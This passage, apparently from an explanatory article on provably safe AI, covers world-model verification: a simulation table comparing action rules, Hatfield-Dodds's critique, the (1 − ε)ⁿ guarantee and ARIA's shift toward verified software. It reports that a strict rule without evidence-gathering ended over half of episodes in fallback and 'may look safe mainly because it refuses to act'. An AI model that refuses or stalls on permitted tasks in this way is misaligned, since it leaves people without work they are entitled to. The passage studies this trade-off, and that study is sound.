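| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Episodes ending in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Act only if safe in every retained world | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, with up to two checks first | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

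The rule for acting was equally strict in the last two rows, and gathering evidence more than doubled the share of tasks completed. Akewar and Ranjan warn that a method without such checks "may look safe mainly because it refuses to act".

The simulation was simple, with three to six worlds per task and checks that always gave the right answer, so real agents would probably do worse. It also showed that too narrow a model is dangerous. When the researchers left the true world out of the candidates about 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%.

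### Can a world model be both sound and informative?

A world model is sound if it includes everything that could really happen, and informative if it rules out enough to prove a useful action safe. Critics doubt that a model of a complex setting can be both. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because developers must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but would rather developers ask directly what could go wrong.

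The talk criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to verify that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers this far beyond present biology, partly because so much human RNA is still unknown. A conservative model that treated every unknown interaction as potentially harmful might be sound, but it would reject many harmless sequences, including some that could become treatments. A list of approved sequences would avoid the need to model the biology, but anyone developing a new vaccine would have to wait for its sequence to be added.

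Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. How useful this guarantee is depends on ε. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed minimum probability of safety is only 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000, but 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000. The proof doesn't provide ε, so someone has to estimate it separately.

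They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that the world is predictable enough to model. But a planner needs only one course of action that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful side effect, so verification could remain infeasible long after such planning becomes possible.

Their remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, since an auditor can then find one like A1, but it does not show that a proof based on those assumptions will permit anything useful.

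The answer probably differs between fields. In software, engineers can define exactly what each instruction does, so a model can be sound without being very wide. Ammann recounts that formally verified components from a US defence research programme withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. No comparable definition exists for human behaviour or most of biology.

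The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its funding in this area towards software. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the agency cancelled a plan to fund specialised ones and expanded its verification tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. By May 2026 the programme was starting with cybersecurity and planned to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as its tools matured. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any difficulty with world models, but the change postpones work on the settings where Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest.

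AI systems that prove theorems faster will make verification easier, but they cannot help when a model includes too many possible worlds, because no proof exists that a useful action is safe in all of them. Ammann counts beneficial applications that go unadopted for lack of trust as a loss, alongside security failures. A hospital or grid operator that required a proof nobody could supply would incur that loss and keep running its existing system.
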